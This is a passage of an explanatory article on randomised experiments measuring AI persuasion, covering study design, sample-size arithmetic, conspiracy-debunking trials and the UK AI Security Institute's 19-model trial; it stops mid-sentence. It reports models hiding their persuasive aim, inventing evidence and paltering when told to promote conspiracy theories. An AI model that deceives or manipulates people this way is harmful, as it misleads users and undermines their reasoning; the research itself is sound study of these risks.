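# Large human experiments on AI persuasion, and whether they keep pace with model releases

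## How a persuasion experiment works

An AI persuasion experiment is a randomised study of how far a conversation with an AI model changes what people think or do. Some participants talk to a model instructed to argue for a position, the others have a conversation with no such purpose, and researchers then compare the two groups. Political scientists have long tested campaign advertisements and doorstep canvassing in much the same way. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can hold thousands of these conversations at once, so the experiments have grown. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people.

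Such results would be most useful to a company or a regulator before a new model is released. Whether they can arrive in time depends largely on how many people an experiment needs, which depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect.

### Why companies and governments measure persuasion

OpenAI made persuasion one of four risk categories in its first Preparedness Framework, which set out how the company would track dangerous capabilities. In April 2024 Anthropic compared three generations of its own models because so little evidence existed on whether larger models persuade better. Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024) reported concern that persuasive models could foster disinformation and push people to act against their own interests. In its first account of its testing plans, Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the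 AI Security Institute, proposed to study how talking with advanced systems affects people, and it listed the ability to persuade or deceive humans among the capabilities it would examine. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later added that people increasingly use AI to research political issues.

Some people doubt that testing before release is the right response. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and turned instead to rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. One AI safety researcher outside the company told Fortune (2025) that this seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before deployment. By contrast, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers always to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.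 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet that code and other laws, covers manipulation again, but describes the approach as exploratory and favours monitoring after release over testing models beforehand.

### One participant's path

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure in full. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used nearly the same procedure in July 2026 to test whether disclosures weaken a chatbot's influence, with 1,500 British adults as participants (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026).

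Participants typically come from Prolific, an online panel that pays people to take part in studies, often around £12 an hour. They first answer an open question about what one thing they would change about the world and why. A language model grades the answer as coherent or incoherent, and two attention checks follow. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr turned away 56 people at the open question and 53 at the attention checks, all before assigning anyone to a group, so these removals could not bias the comparison between groups.

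She then reads a policy proposal and uses three sliders, each running from 0 to 100, to show whether she opposes or supports the policy, whether she thinks it would be a bad idea, and whether she thinks it would have good consequences. The researchers reverse the "bad idea" score so that a high number always means support, then average the three scores to get her first attitude rating.

Software now assigns her at random to a persuading model or to a comparison conversation. The persuading model has instructions, hidden from her, to argue for the policy, lead with evidence and new information, and not reveal the aim. A turn is one message from her and one reply. She must complete two turns and may continue up to a limit, commonly ten. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the median conversation about a policy lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

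Afterwards she moves the same three sliders again, rates the conversation and reads an explanation of the study. Some teams write to participants later to see how much of the change has lasted. This follow-up came after one month in the 19-model trial and after about five to ten months in the trial with expert persuaders.

### Random assignment and the control group

Researchers assign participants to groups at random so that the groups are alike on average, even in traits that no one measured. If people instead chose whether to discuss a policy with a persuasive chatbot, those who did would probably be more curious about politics or more open to the policy, and researchers couldn't separate the effects of those differences from the chatbot's influence. Random assignment still leaves small differences by chance. In the disclosure experiment, the three groups began with average ratings of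 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3.

The control group accounts for changes in ratings that persuasion didn't cause. A person may think harder about a policy simply because a survey raised it, or answer differently the second time for no reason. Talking with an AI may also change ratings, whatever the subject. This was a particular risk in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), because six of its twelve discussion topics concerned chatbots, and a few minutes with any chatbot might change someone's opinion of them. Control participants therefore chatted with an AI about travel. In an active control like this one, participants do the same kind of activity on a neutral subject.

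Even with an active control, a difference between groups could arise because participants say what they think the researchers want to hear. Someone who has just heard ten minutes of argument for a policy can guess which answer the researchers might want, while someone who chatted about travel cannot. Follow-ups help because an effect that is still present months later is hard to explain this way, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the study of expert persuaders.

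Some experiments use a control other than a neutral chat, which affects how to read their results. In the disclosure experiment, the control group talked with the persuasive chatbot but saw no label, so its 12.6-point rise is a before-and-after change, with no neutral group's change to subtract from it. Google DeepMind's researchers compared their model with cards of one-sided text. That comparison measures only what the AI adds beyond the effect of reading the cards, which is less than its total influence.

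### Calculating the persuasive effect

The persuasive effect is the average second rating in the persuasion group minus the average second rating in the control group. If both groups start at 50, and the persuasion group ends at 60 while the control group ends at 51, the effect is 9 percentage points. The persuasion might have moved everyone by nine points or one person in ten by ninety, so the result does not mean that 9% of people changed sides.

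Researchers fit a regression, a statistical model that predicts each person's second rating from their first rating and their group. The regression in the expert-persuader study also accounts for the policy under discussion, the number of conversations the participant has already had, and the particular persuader. The first rating explains most of the variation, because people disagree widely about policies before anyone tries to persuade them. Accounting for it leaves much less unexplained variation, which makes the effect easier to detect. The spread of the remaining variation is called the residual standard deviation.

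### Why the experiments are large

The number of people that a comparison needs follows from a standard formula, which *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculation, gives in general form:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

- **n** is the number of people in each of two equal groups.
- **2** enters because both group averages are uncertain, and the uncertainties add.
- **1.96** sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%: if there is no real difference, one experiment in twenty will still appear to find one.
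- **0.84** sets the power at 80%: if the difference is real and of size d, four experiments in five will detect it.
- **SD** is the standard deviation of the ratings, here the residual one.
- **d** is the smallest difference, in points, that the researchers want to be able to detect.

This example assumes a residual standard deviation of 18 points, which is realistic. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr planned their experiment using a pilot standard deviation of 24.5 and assumed that the first rating would explain 45% of the variance, which leaves a residual standard deviation of 24.5 × √0.55, or about 18.

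Detecting an 8-point difference then requires n = 2 × 7.84 × 324 / 64, or about 80 people per group. A 4-point difference takes about 320 per group, and a 1-point difference about 5,100. The difference is squared in the formula, so halving the expected effect quadruples the sample, as *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* states. The first rating also reduces the sample needed. Without it, the standard deviation would be 24.5, and the 8-point comparison would need about 147 people per group instead of 80.

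Modern chatbots often move opinion by around ten points when told to persuade, so showing that a model persuades at all takes only about 160 participants. They would cost about £640 before the panel's fees, at £12 an hour and an assumed 20 minutes each. Ranking two persuasive models takes far more people, because the experiment has to measure the gap between them. In the 19-model trial, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.76 points and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.51. The formula gives about 3,250 people per model for a reliable test of that 1.25-point gap. A 1-point gap takes about 10,200 people for a single pair, or roughly £41,000 in payments on the same assumptions, and each additional model adds about 5,100 people.

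Small samples also make "no difference" an easy result to misread. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 participants, which sounds ample, and found no significant overall difference between six companies' models. But they tested for differences topic by topic, and after the control group is set aside that leaves about 43 people per model on each topic. With an 18-point residual standard deviation, groups of that size would reliably reveal only gaps of about 11 points. The models may well be equally influential, but an experiment of this shape would have missed most differences anyone would expect. (Their models also had no instruction to persuade, which tends to shrink effects and the gaps between them.)

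Budget often determines the sample size. Hackenburg and colleagues ran no power calculation for the contest with expert persuaders. They recruited as many people as the panel, timetable and budget allowed, aiming for about 1,000 conversations with each class of human persuader. On the illustrative figures, an experiment with groups of 1,000 can detect differences of a little over two points.

### Reading the results

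A **confidence interval** shows how uncertain an estimate is. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told participants that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, its influence was 6.8 points lower than when it was only labeled as AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4 to 9.3. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. If the interval excludes zero, the effect is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

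**Preregistration** means publishing the design and planned analysis before collecting data. An experiment with several outcomes and a dozen subgroups gives researchers many chances to find an effect by accident, and a public plan stops them from presenting a lucky result as the one they were looking for. A project can be partly preregistered. For example, the main expert-persuader experiments were preregistered, but the follow-up survey of September 2026 was not.

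**Attrition** is the loss of participants after assignment. It does little harm if every group loses the same kind of people, but if people irritated by a persuader quit early, those who remain will make it look more persuasive than it was. In the 19-model trial, losses ran from 1.7% to 3.5%, with some evidence that they differed between conditions. The researchers repeated their analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and the main results held. In the contest with expert persuaders, dropout differed between conditions in two of the four experiments. The team calculated how much selective dropout could have distorted the AI's lead over humans, and the AI remained ahead after allowing for it.

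**Odds ratios** compare two groups on a yes-or-no outcome. If 30 of 100 people sign a petition after talking with an AI, the odds of signing are 30 to 70. If 20 of 100 sign in the comparison group, the odds are 20 to 80. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, where 1 would mean no difference. Comparing an odds ratio with a percentage-point effect requires knowing the comparison group's rate. In this example, 1.7 corresponds to a rise of ten percentage points, but if only 2% of the comparison group had signed, the same ratio would correspond to a rise of less than 1.5 points.

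### Attitudes and behaviour

A slider records what people say they think, but elections and fundraising drives depend on what people do, which can differ. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions and counted only those who went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, conversation with an AI raised signing by 19.7 percentage points over a neutral chat. The conditions that most increased support for a petition did not produce the most signatures. Instructing the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it was the worst of the eight strategies tested at getting people to sign.

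The correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour was close to zero, but it rests on only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other. The eight strategies also differed little in how many signatures they won, which makes any correlation hard to detect. These results suggest only that a ranking of models by attitude change may not carry over to behaviour. Signing a petition or making a small donation is also a much smaller act than changing a vote or a medical decision.

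### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is the harmful kind, in which the persuader deliberately bypasses the other person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers evidence and sound reasons, is open about its goal, and succeeds only if the case survives scrutiny.

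A ten-point shift on a slider looks the same whether the model cited accurate statistics or invented them. Akbulut and her colleagues at Google therefore measure both efficacy and propensity. Efficacy is how far the model changes beliefs or behaviour. Propensity is how often it uses manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, whether or not they work. To measure propensity, they use another language model to search the transcripts for eight such techniques.

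The standard experiment falls between the two categories. Its most effective prompt tells the model to rely on facts, which sounds like rational persuasion, but also to hide that it is trying to persuade, which fails the test of openness. The concealment seems to make the model more persuasive. Participants in the disclosure experiment who saw the chatbot's instructions beforehand moved by 6.3 points, about half as far as those who did not.

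## Conversations about conspiracy beliefs

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier rebuttals of conspiracy theories had failed because they were generic and didn't address the particular evidence that each believer found convincing. A language model can respond to that evidence directly. Psychologists have often explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they serve, such as a wish for certainty or for a sense of control. If so, evidence should do little to weaken them. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which reports the experiment, appeared in *Science* in September 2024. Later teams reused its procedure, and in some cases reversed it by having models argue for conspiracy theories.

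### The 2024 experiment

American adults on an online panel described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest GPT-4 model at the time, condensed the theory into one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers analysed only those who gave it at least 50.

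GPT-4 Turbo then received the participant's theory, reasons and rating, with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the person to stop believing it. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversation ran for three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies were often hundreds of words long. The control group had an equally long conversation with the model about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs.

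In the first of two studies, debunking lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.8 to 19.7. The second study dropped an opening questionnaire about famous conspiracies, which might have suggested theories to participants, and blocked pasting so that they couldn't have a chatbot write their answers. The effect was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). It was 11.0 points in a supplementary study on a panel known for inattentive respondents. Debunking also lowered belief in theories about contentious political subjects, such as fraud in the 2020 presidential election (10.6 points) and the COVID-19 pandemic (11.8). Belief fell by only 5.8 points among people who rated the theory as extremely important to their worldview.

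The researchers surveyed the first study's participants again after ten days and two months. Between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey, average belief changed by an estimated 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 2.3. About a third of the participants had dropped out by then, at almost the same rate in both groups. When the researchers assumed that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original belief, an effect of 12.7 points remained. But that calculation counted only 14% of participants as missing, which fits the ten-day survey better than the two-month one.

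Beliefs that the conversation did not address also shifted slightly. Across 15 well-known conspiracy theories, average belief fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Among theories that a participant had believed at the start, average belief fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 points in the control group, and the groups still differed by 5.3 points after two months.

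To check whether the model had persuaded people with true statements, the researchers hired a professional fact-checker, who examined 128 claims from sample conversations on the 11 main topics. The checker rated 127 true (99.2%), one misleading and none false. This was a small sample from more than a thousand debunking conversations, but it showed no sign that the model relied on made-up claims.

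The evidence on behaviour is weaker. Participants in the debunking conversations said they would be more likely to unfollow accounts that promoted the theory and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory did not fall detectably. The researchers also tried to measure a real action by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and letting the participant sign it. Only about half of the petitions opposed the theory, so the researchers discarded the measure. For one participant who thought the government was hiding aliens, the model wrote a petition calling for more openness about aliens.

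### What the 20% measures

The experiment is best known for reducing conspiracy belief by about 20% relative to its starting level. The fall in scale points is smaller. In the first study, belief fell by 21.4% in the debunking group and 1.0% in the control group. In the second, the drops were 19.4% and 2.9%. These figures imply average starting ratings of roughly 82 and 75, so a typical believer's rating fell from about 80 to about 64.

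A rating of 64 still leans towards the theory. In the first study, most people who argued with GPT-4 Turbo finished at or above the midpoint of the scale; 27.4% finished below it, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

The average also includes people whose belief did not change or grew stronger after they talked to the model. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) examined volunteers on the website the researchers had set up for the public to try the procedure. Of these volunteers, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The most common pair of ratings was 100 before and 100 after. The site had no control group, its visitors were highly educated and mostly Democrats, and a third of those who finished withheld their data. The percentages describe people who chose to argue with a chatbot called DebunkBot, so they can't be generalized to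 all conspiracy believers.

### The correction of the data

By mid-June 2026, *Science* had attached an expression of concern to the paper, a notice alerting readers to a possible problem while the journal investigates. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the authors learned that others would struggle to reproduce some of the published values. They then found that the screening rules in their analysis code did not match those in the paper, and that a code-merging error had added stray rows, spliced together from other records, to the public dataset. The abstract of the authors' manuscript gives a sample of 2,190 believers, but its methods section lists 774 in the first study and 1,553 in the second, a total of 2,327.

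*Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is an entry in Dryad, a public repository for research data. Its version of 29 September 2026 is labelled a correction archive because it supplies newly screened data. The two corrected samples contain 748 and 1,346 people, of whom 2,044 gave a rating both before and after the conversation. The main analysis therefore includes about 7% fewer people than the 2,190 originally reported.

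The conclusions did not change. The revised abstract still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months, and effects on unrelated conspiracies and on intentions. The authors had already told *Science* that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. Exact values such as 16.8 points come from the 2024 analysis, and the corrected values may differ slightly.

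Outside replications are better evidence of whether the effect would recur in new people, which reanalysing the same data cannot show. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who was not an author, told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. He also argued that journals should rerun an author's data and code before accepting a paper, which might have caught these errors two years earlier.

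### Which part of the conversation does the work

A conversation with GPT-4 Turbo gives a believer counter-evidence, polite attention, and an opponent that may seem impartial because it is a machine. Any of these might explain the effect. *Just the facts*, a follow-up experiment with 1,297 people, compared eight versions of the debunking conversation, each with some feature altered. Debunking worked in most of them, so the effect does not depend on one incidental detail of the original set-up. As its title suggests, the paper favours counter-evidence as the explanation.

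Two experiments tested whether chatbots persuade people because people regard machines as impartial. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person. It concluded that chatbots succeed despite, rather than because of, people knowing that they are AI.

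Appeals to a person's values don't seem to add much either. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The model tailored its information to the participant in one version and tailored its case to the participant's values in another. Both versions reduced belief more than a control conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong, with no significant difference between them. The model checked the participant's claims in both, so the experiment shows only that adding appeals to values to a factual rebuttal brought no detectable gain.

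Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder case, because they are centuries old and closely tied to group identity. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues assigned 1,224 American adults who endorsed such a theory to either a debunking conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of two control conditions. Debunking substantially reduced belief, and participants who began with an unfavourable view of Jews came to view them more favourably. The ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism and supported the study, describes the reduction as durable. Rabb and colleagues also regard factual content as the main cause. Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-authored both this study and the one on election fraud, so neither is an independent check on their explanation.

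How persuasive a fact is depends partly on whether people trust its apparent source. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among economists in conversations with people who held economic misconceptions. It persuaded them less when they had reason to think it was politically biased. The effect in the 2024 experiment was also larger among people who had more trust in AI and in institutions. Relying on trust in this way is sensible for someone who can't verify a claim on the spot.

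### Persuading people to adopt conspiracy beliefs

In all of these experiments the model argued for the accurate side. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 3,996 Americans, in which models argued for either side. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue that it was true or that it was false. Starting with undecided people made the two directions comparable, because confirmed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways.

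The first study used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further to remove nearly all safeguards. The second used the standard version, and in the third, researchers told that version to argue using only accurate claims. The fourth used models from four companies with their normal safeguards but gave them explicit permission to invent evidence. Another AI system with web access fact-checked the models' claims.

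| Model | Change in belief when promoting (points) | Change in belief when debunking (points) | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

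With GPT-4o, promoting and debunking conspiracy theories had effects of about the same size unless the model had to be accurate. The standard version's safeguards made almost no difference, because it tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. The fourth company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, followed the instruction to promote in only 21.4% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others. As a result, people assigned to be talked into a conspiracy theory ended up believing it 14.0 points less.

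These figures compare belief before and after the conversation, with no control group that discussed a neutral topic. The researchers justified this by noting that belief had barely changed in the control groups of earlier experiments. Starting belief also differed from that in the 2024 experiment. It averaged 55 in the first study, so the 12.1-point fall is again a relative drop of about 22%, although it is several points smaller than the 2024 effect.

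Similar averages came from different patterns of change. In the first study, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Promotion more often produced a small rise, as if people had concluded that there might be something in the theory. Participants nonetheless rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger and more informative, and they found it less adversarial. (A pooled analysis in the same paper reports better ratings for the debunking model, and the authors do not reconcile the two.)

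The new beliefs were easy to reverse. After the first study's conversations promoting conspiracy beliefs, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is reassuring about the experiment's effect on its participants, but less so about deception elsewhere, where people aren't told minutes later that they were misled.

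The fourth study also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2 points. Promotion had much weaker effects. Claude and Grok each raised supportive posting by just under nine points, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and Gemini had no detectable effect. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they partly believe. These results are stated intentions, like those in the 2024 experiment, because participants didn't publish their posts.

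### Facts or a fluent case

One interpretation of the 2024 result is that facts change minds, and some details of the experiment support it. About 1% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control research. GPT-4 Turbo was also told to talk them out of it, but their belief did not fall, and the effect differed from the effect on other theories by about 21 points. This group had only about two dozen people, but if fluency were enough, the model should have been able to talk them out of true beliefs too.

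But debunking experiments can't show whether accurate evidence or fluent argument persuades people, because a model arguing for the truth has both. The promotion experiments separate the two. Standard GPT-4o made false claims five times as often when promoting conspiracy beliefs as when debunking them (22.8% against 4.5%), yet it changed people's beliefs about as much. Gemini raised belief by 16 points with claims that were almost all false. Participants were not responding to accuracy, which they had little means of checking during the conversation.

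When the researchers told GPT-4o to be accurate, the effect of promotion fell by about two thirds, even though it still wrote fluently and made nearly as many substantive claims (an average of 12.0 per conversation across both sides, compared with 12.6). Debunking stayed roughly as strong. Some of the drop came from conversations in which GPT-4o refused to promote the theory or began arguing against it. In the conversations where it did promote the theory, its effect was still only 64% of the standard model's. The support it could find for a conspiracy theory without inventing anything was evidently less convincing.

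The account that fits best lies between the two, and Costello and colleagues also favour it. It holds that people respond to apparent evidence. A claim must be specific, relevant and from a source they don't distrust, but it need not be true. The UK AI Security Institute's trial of 19 models likewise linked political persuasion to the number of checkable claims. The truth has an advantage when the speaker must be accurate, because supporters of false theories then run short of good material. Most of that advantage disappears if the speaker is allowed to invent evidence.

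Accurate claims can still mislead. When instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief by 4.6 points, partly by choosing suggestive true facts and leaving out their context, which the researchers call paltering. Across the first two studies, promotion raised belief by about 11 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. A fact-checker who assesses claims one at a time would approve many of those claims.

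### Persuasive ability and willingness to persuade

The 2024 experiment showed that a short conversation with one model could shift firmly held beliefs by 12 to 17 points, which few people had expected. It was not designed to rank models or to measure how much more persuasive GPT-4 Turbo was than a well-written article containing the same evidence. The subject also favored the model, because evidence against well-known conspiracy theories is plentiful and common in its training data. Neither side of a disputed tax policy has such an advantage, so the results are a poor guide to how far the same model would move ordinary political opinions.

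The later experiments tested a wider range of models, and their results suggest that newer ones may persuade more. Claude Opus 4.6 raised conspiracy belief by 23.2 points (95% confidence interval 19.9 to 26.4), about twice the 11.9 points for standard GPT-4o (10.3 to 13.4). The models may not account for the whole difference, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and participants in the later study also wrote social media posts. With about 160 people per model and direction, smaller differences between companies' models remain uncertain.

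GPT-5.2 poses a different problem for release decisions. Its score for promoting conspiracies was negative, yet it shifted people's beliefs a long way in the direction it argued. The low score reflects the model's tendency to refuse, and a user who got around the safeguards might get a very different result. The first study avoided this problem by removing GPT-4o's safeguards before testing it. This made little difference, because the standard GPT-4o complied anyway. It would matter far more for a model that usually refuses, because a test with safeguards on would not show how persuasive the model could be without them.

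## The UK AI Security Institute's trial of 19 models

The conspiracy experiments did not explain why one model persuades better than another. Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities tried to explain this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which they released in July 2025 and published in *Science* that December. They tested four possible causes: the model's scale, its training after it has learned from bulk text (post-training), the instructions it follows, and the information it has about the person it is talking to.

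### The three experiments

All three experiments followed the usual procedure and had British adults discuss political positions with AI models. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The experiments differed mainly in which models they used and how the researchers had prepared those models.

| Experiment | Participants | Models | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,560 | 13 models, from a very small Qwen model to GPT-4o | Models of different scale |
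| 2 | 27,605 | Two Llama 3.1 models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | Models with and without extra training or selection for persuasion |
| 3 | 19,812 | Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 | Leading commercial models, with and without selection for persuasion |

Alibaba makes the Qwen models, Meta makes the Llama models, and Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok. In every experiment, software also chose at random which of eight persuasion strategies the model used and whether it received personal information about the participant. Some participants in the first and third experiments read a short written message instead of having a conversation.

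The first experiment included a second conversation, always with GPT-4o, which provided training data for the later experiments. The first conversations in that experiment covered ten issues from opinion polls. All other conversations drew on a list of 697 positions, which the researchers compiled from polling topics and GPT-4o's suggestions, then checked by hand.

The total of 76,977 participants counts many people more than once. There were 42,357 different people, based on their Prolific account numbers. Random assignment still makes the groups within each experiment comparable, but people taking part for the second or third time may have had a better idea of what the chatbot was meant to do.

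### Model scale

The researchers measured scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model on bulk text. Commercial models are hard to compare by scale because each company also applies its own post-training. To isolate the effect of scale, the team gave ten openly available Qwen and Llama models the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations.

Among these ten models, each tenfold increase in compute raised the persuasive effect by 1.83 percentage points (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). The smallest model moved opinion by 1.2 points, and the largest, which used about 5,000 times as much compute, moved it by 8.7. When the researchers included the commercial models, the gain was 1.59 points per tenfold increase (1.07 to 2.13).

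For models with their developers' own post-training, the gain was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. This is weak evidence that scale stops mattering among the best models. The interval includes the 1.59-point gain, and the test for a difference between the two groups of models only just reached significance. The compute figures for commercial models are also outside estimates. The one for GPT-4.5 relies on industry insiders' remarks that it used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

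Post-training seems to matter more at this level. In the third experiment, OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.62 points and its March 2025 version by 11.76. Across all conditions in that experiment, the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive (2.91 to 4.09). The researchers' trend line predicts a smaller gain, 3.19 points, from a hundredfold increase in compute.

They attribute the gap to post-training because the two versions are thought to be the same size, but OpenAI's methods are not public. A comparison within the first experiment supports their reading, and here the size is known. Alibaba's own chat version of its 72-billion-parameter Qwen model moved opinion by 8.7 points, while the same model with the researchers' simple training managed 6.3. (Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.)

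The March version of GPT-4o was about a third more persuasive than the August version, though both had the same name. Anyone who relied on a test of the August version to decide whether to release the March one would have underestimated how persuasive it was.

### The earlier study of single messages

Several of the same researchers had already studied how model size affects the persuasiveness of written messages. In April and May 2024 they had 24 models write arguments of about 200 words on ten American policy issues, then recruited 25,982 American adults, most of whom read one argument each. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Persuasiveness rose by about 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameters (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count). Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as Claude 3 Opus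 and GPT-4 Turbo, which were then among the best available.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* that there was an "imminent ceiling" on how much more persuasive larger models could become. In the journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), they wrote more cautiously that single political messages "may soon reach an effective ceiling".

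The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. If every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same amount of persuasion, returns are diminishing, because going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters adds no more than going from 1 billion to 10 billion. Both studies found roughly this pattern in the models they tested, but they differ about what happens with larger models.

For single messages, the researchers compared five curves, and the one that fitted best levelled off. It implied that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and that a model with 30 trillion would be about 1.25 points more persuasive. A power law fitted somewhat worse but was not decisively ruled out, and it implied a gain of perhaps five points. The later trial's straight line predicts gains of 1.59 points from ten times the compute and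 3.19 from a hundred times. Larger models usually train on more text too, so a hundredfold increase in parameters normally takes more than a hundred times the compute. The earlier study's best-fitting curve therefore clearly predicted smaller gains than the later trial's line.

The single-message study also offered a reason for the levelling-off. Small models often wrote incoherent text, wandered off the subject or argued for the wrong side. Once the researchers accounted for these failures, size no longer predicted persuasiveness, and the best models had already stopped making such mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues treat this explanation as tentative, since coherence may accompany some other ability that they did not measure. Larger models may also have more room to improve in conversation, which is harder than writing a short essay because the model has to answer objections it could not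 have foreseen.

The later trial provides a rough check on the forecast. Messages written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points and those by GPT-4.5 by 6.9, although GPT-4.5 used an estimated five or six times as much compute. In conversation, GPT-4.5 moved opinion about 1.9 points more than the same version of GPT-4o. These results fit small gains for messages and larger ones for conversations, but the 0.8-point gap between the two sets of messages is imprecise because they came from different experiments on different issues. The larger effects of newer models in the conspiracy experiments also came from conversations, so they provide little evidence about the forecast for single messages.

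### Conversations compared with written messages

Talking with GPT-4o moved opinion by 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written (1.5 to 4.4). For GPT-4.5 the advantage was 3.6 points (2.6 to 4.7). Earlier experiments in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) did not find interaction clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. The British trial was much larger, so it could detect a smaller difference. It does not show that the back-and-forth itself caused the advantage, because a nine-minute conversation also contains far more argument than a 200-word message. A long article with the same content might have moved opinion more than the short message did.

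The advantage did not last. The researchers surveyed participants in the first experiment again after a month:

| | Immediately (points) | After one month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First conversation with GPT-4o | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| Second conversation with GPT-4o | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Written message | 6.1 | 3.0 |

After a month, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained, which the paper presents as evidence of durable change. But about half of the written message's effect remained too, and the first conversation's lead over it had shrunk significantly, to about 0.2 points. The one-month estimates are uncertain by a point or more in each direction, so some advantage may have survived, but the results don't show that conversations are much better than messages at changing opinions lastingly. The effect of the conspiracy conversations had not detectably faded after two months. One possible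 reason for the difference is that people keep hearing arguments about live political issues, while few hear more about their conspiracy theory.

### Training and selecting for persuasion

The second experiment tested two ways of making a model more persuasive. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This raised the persuasive effect of the two Llama models by only 0.26 points, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.69.

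The other method uses a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies by how persuasive they are likely to be. It worked as follows:

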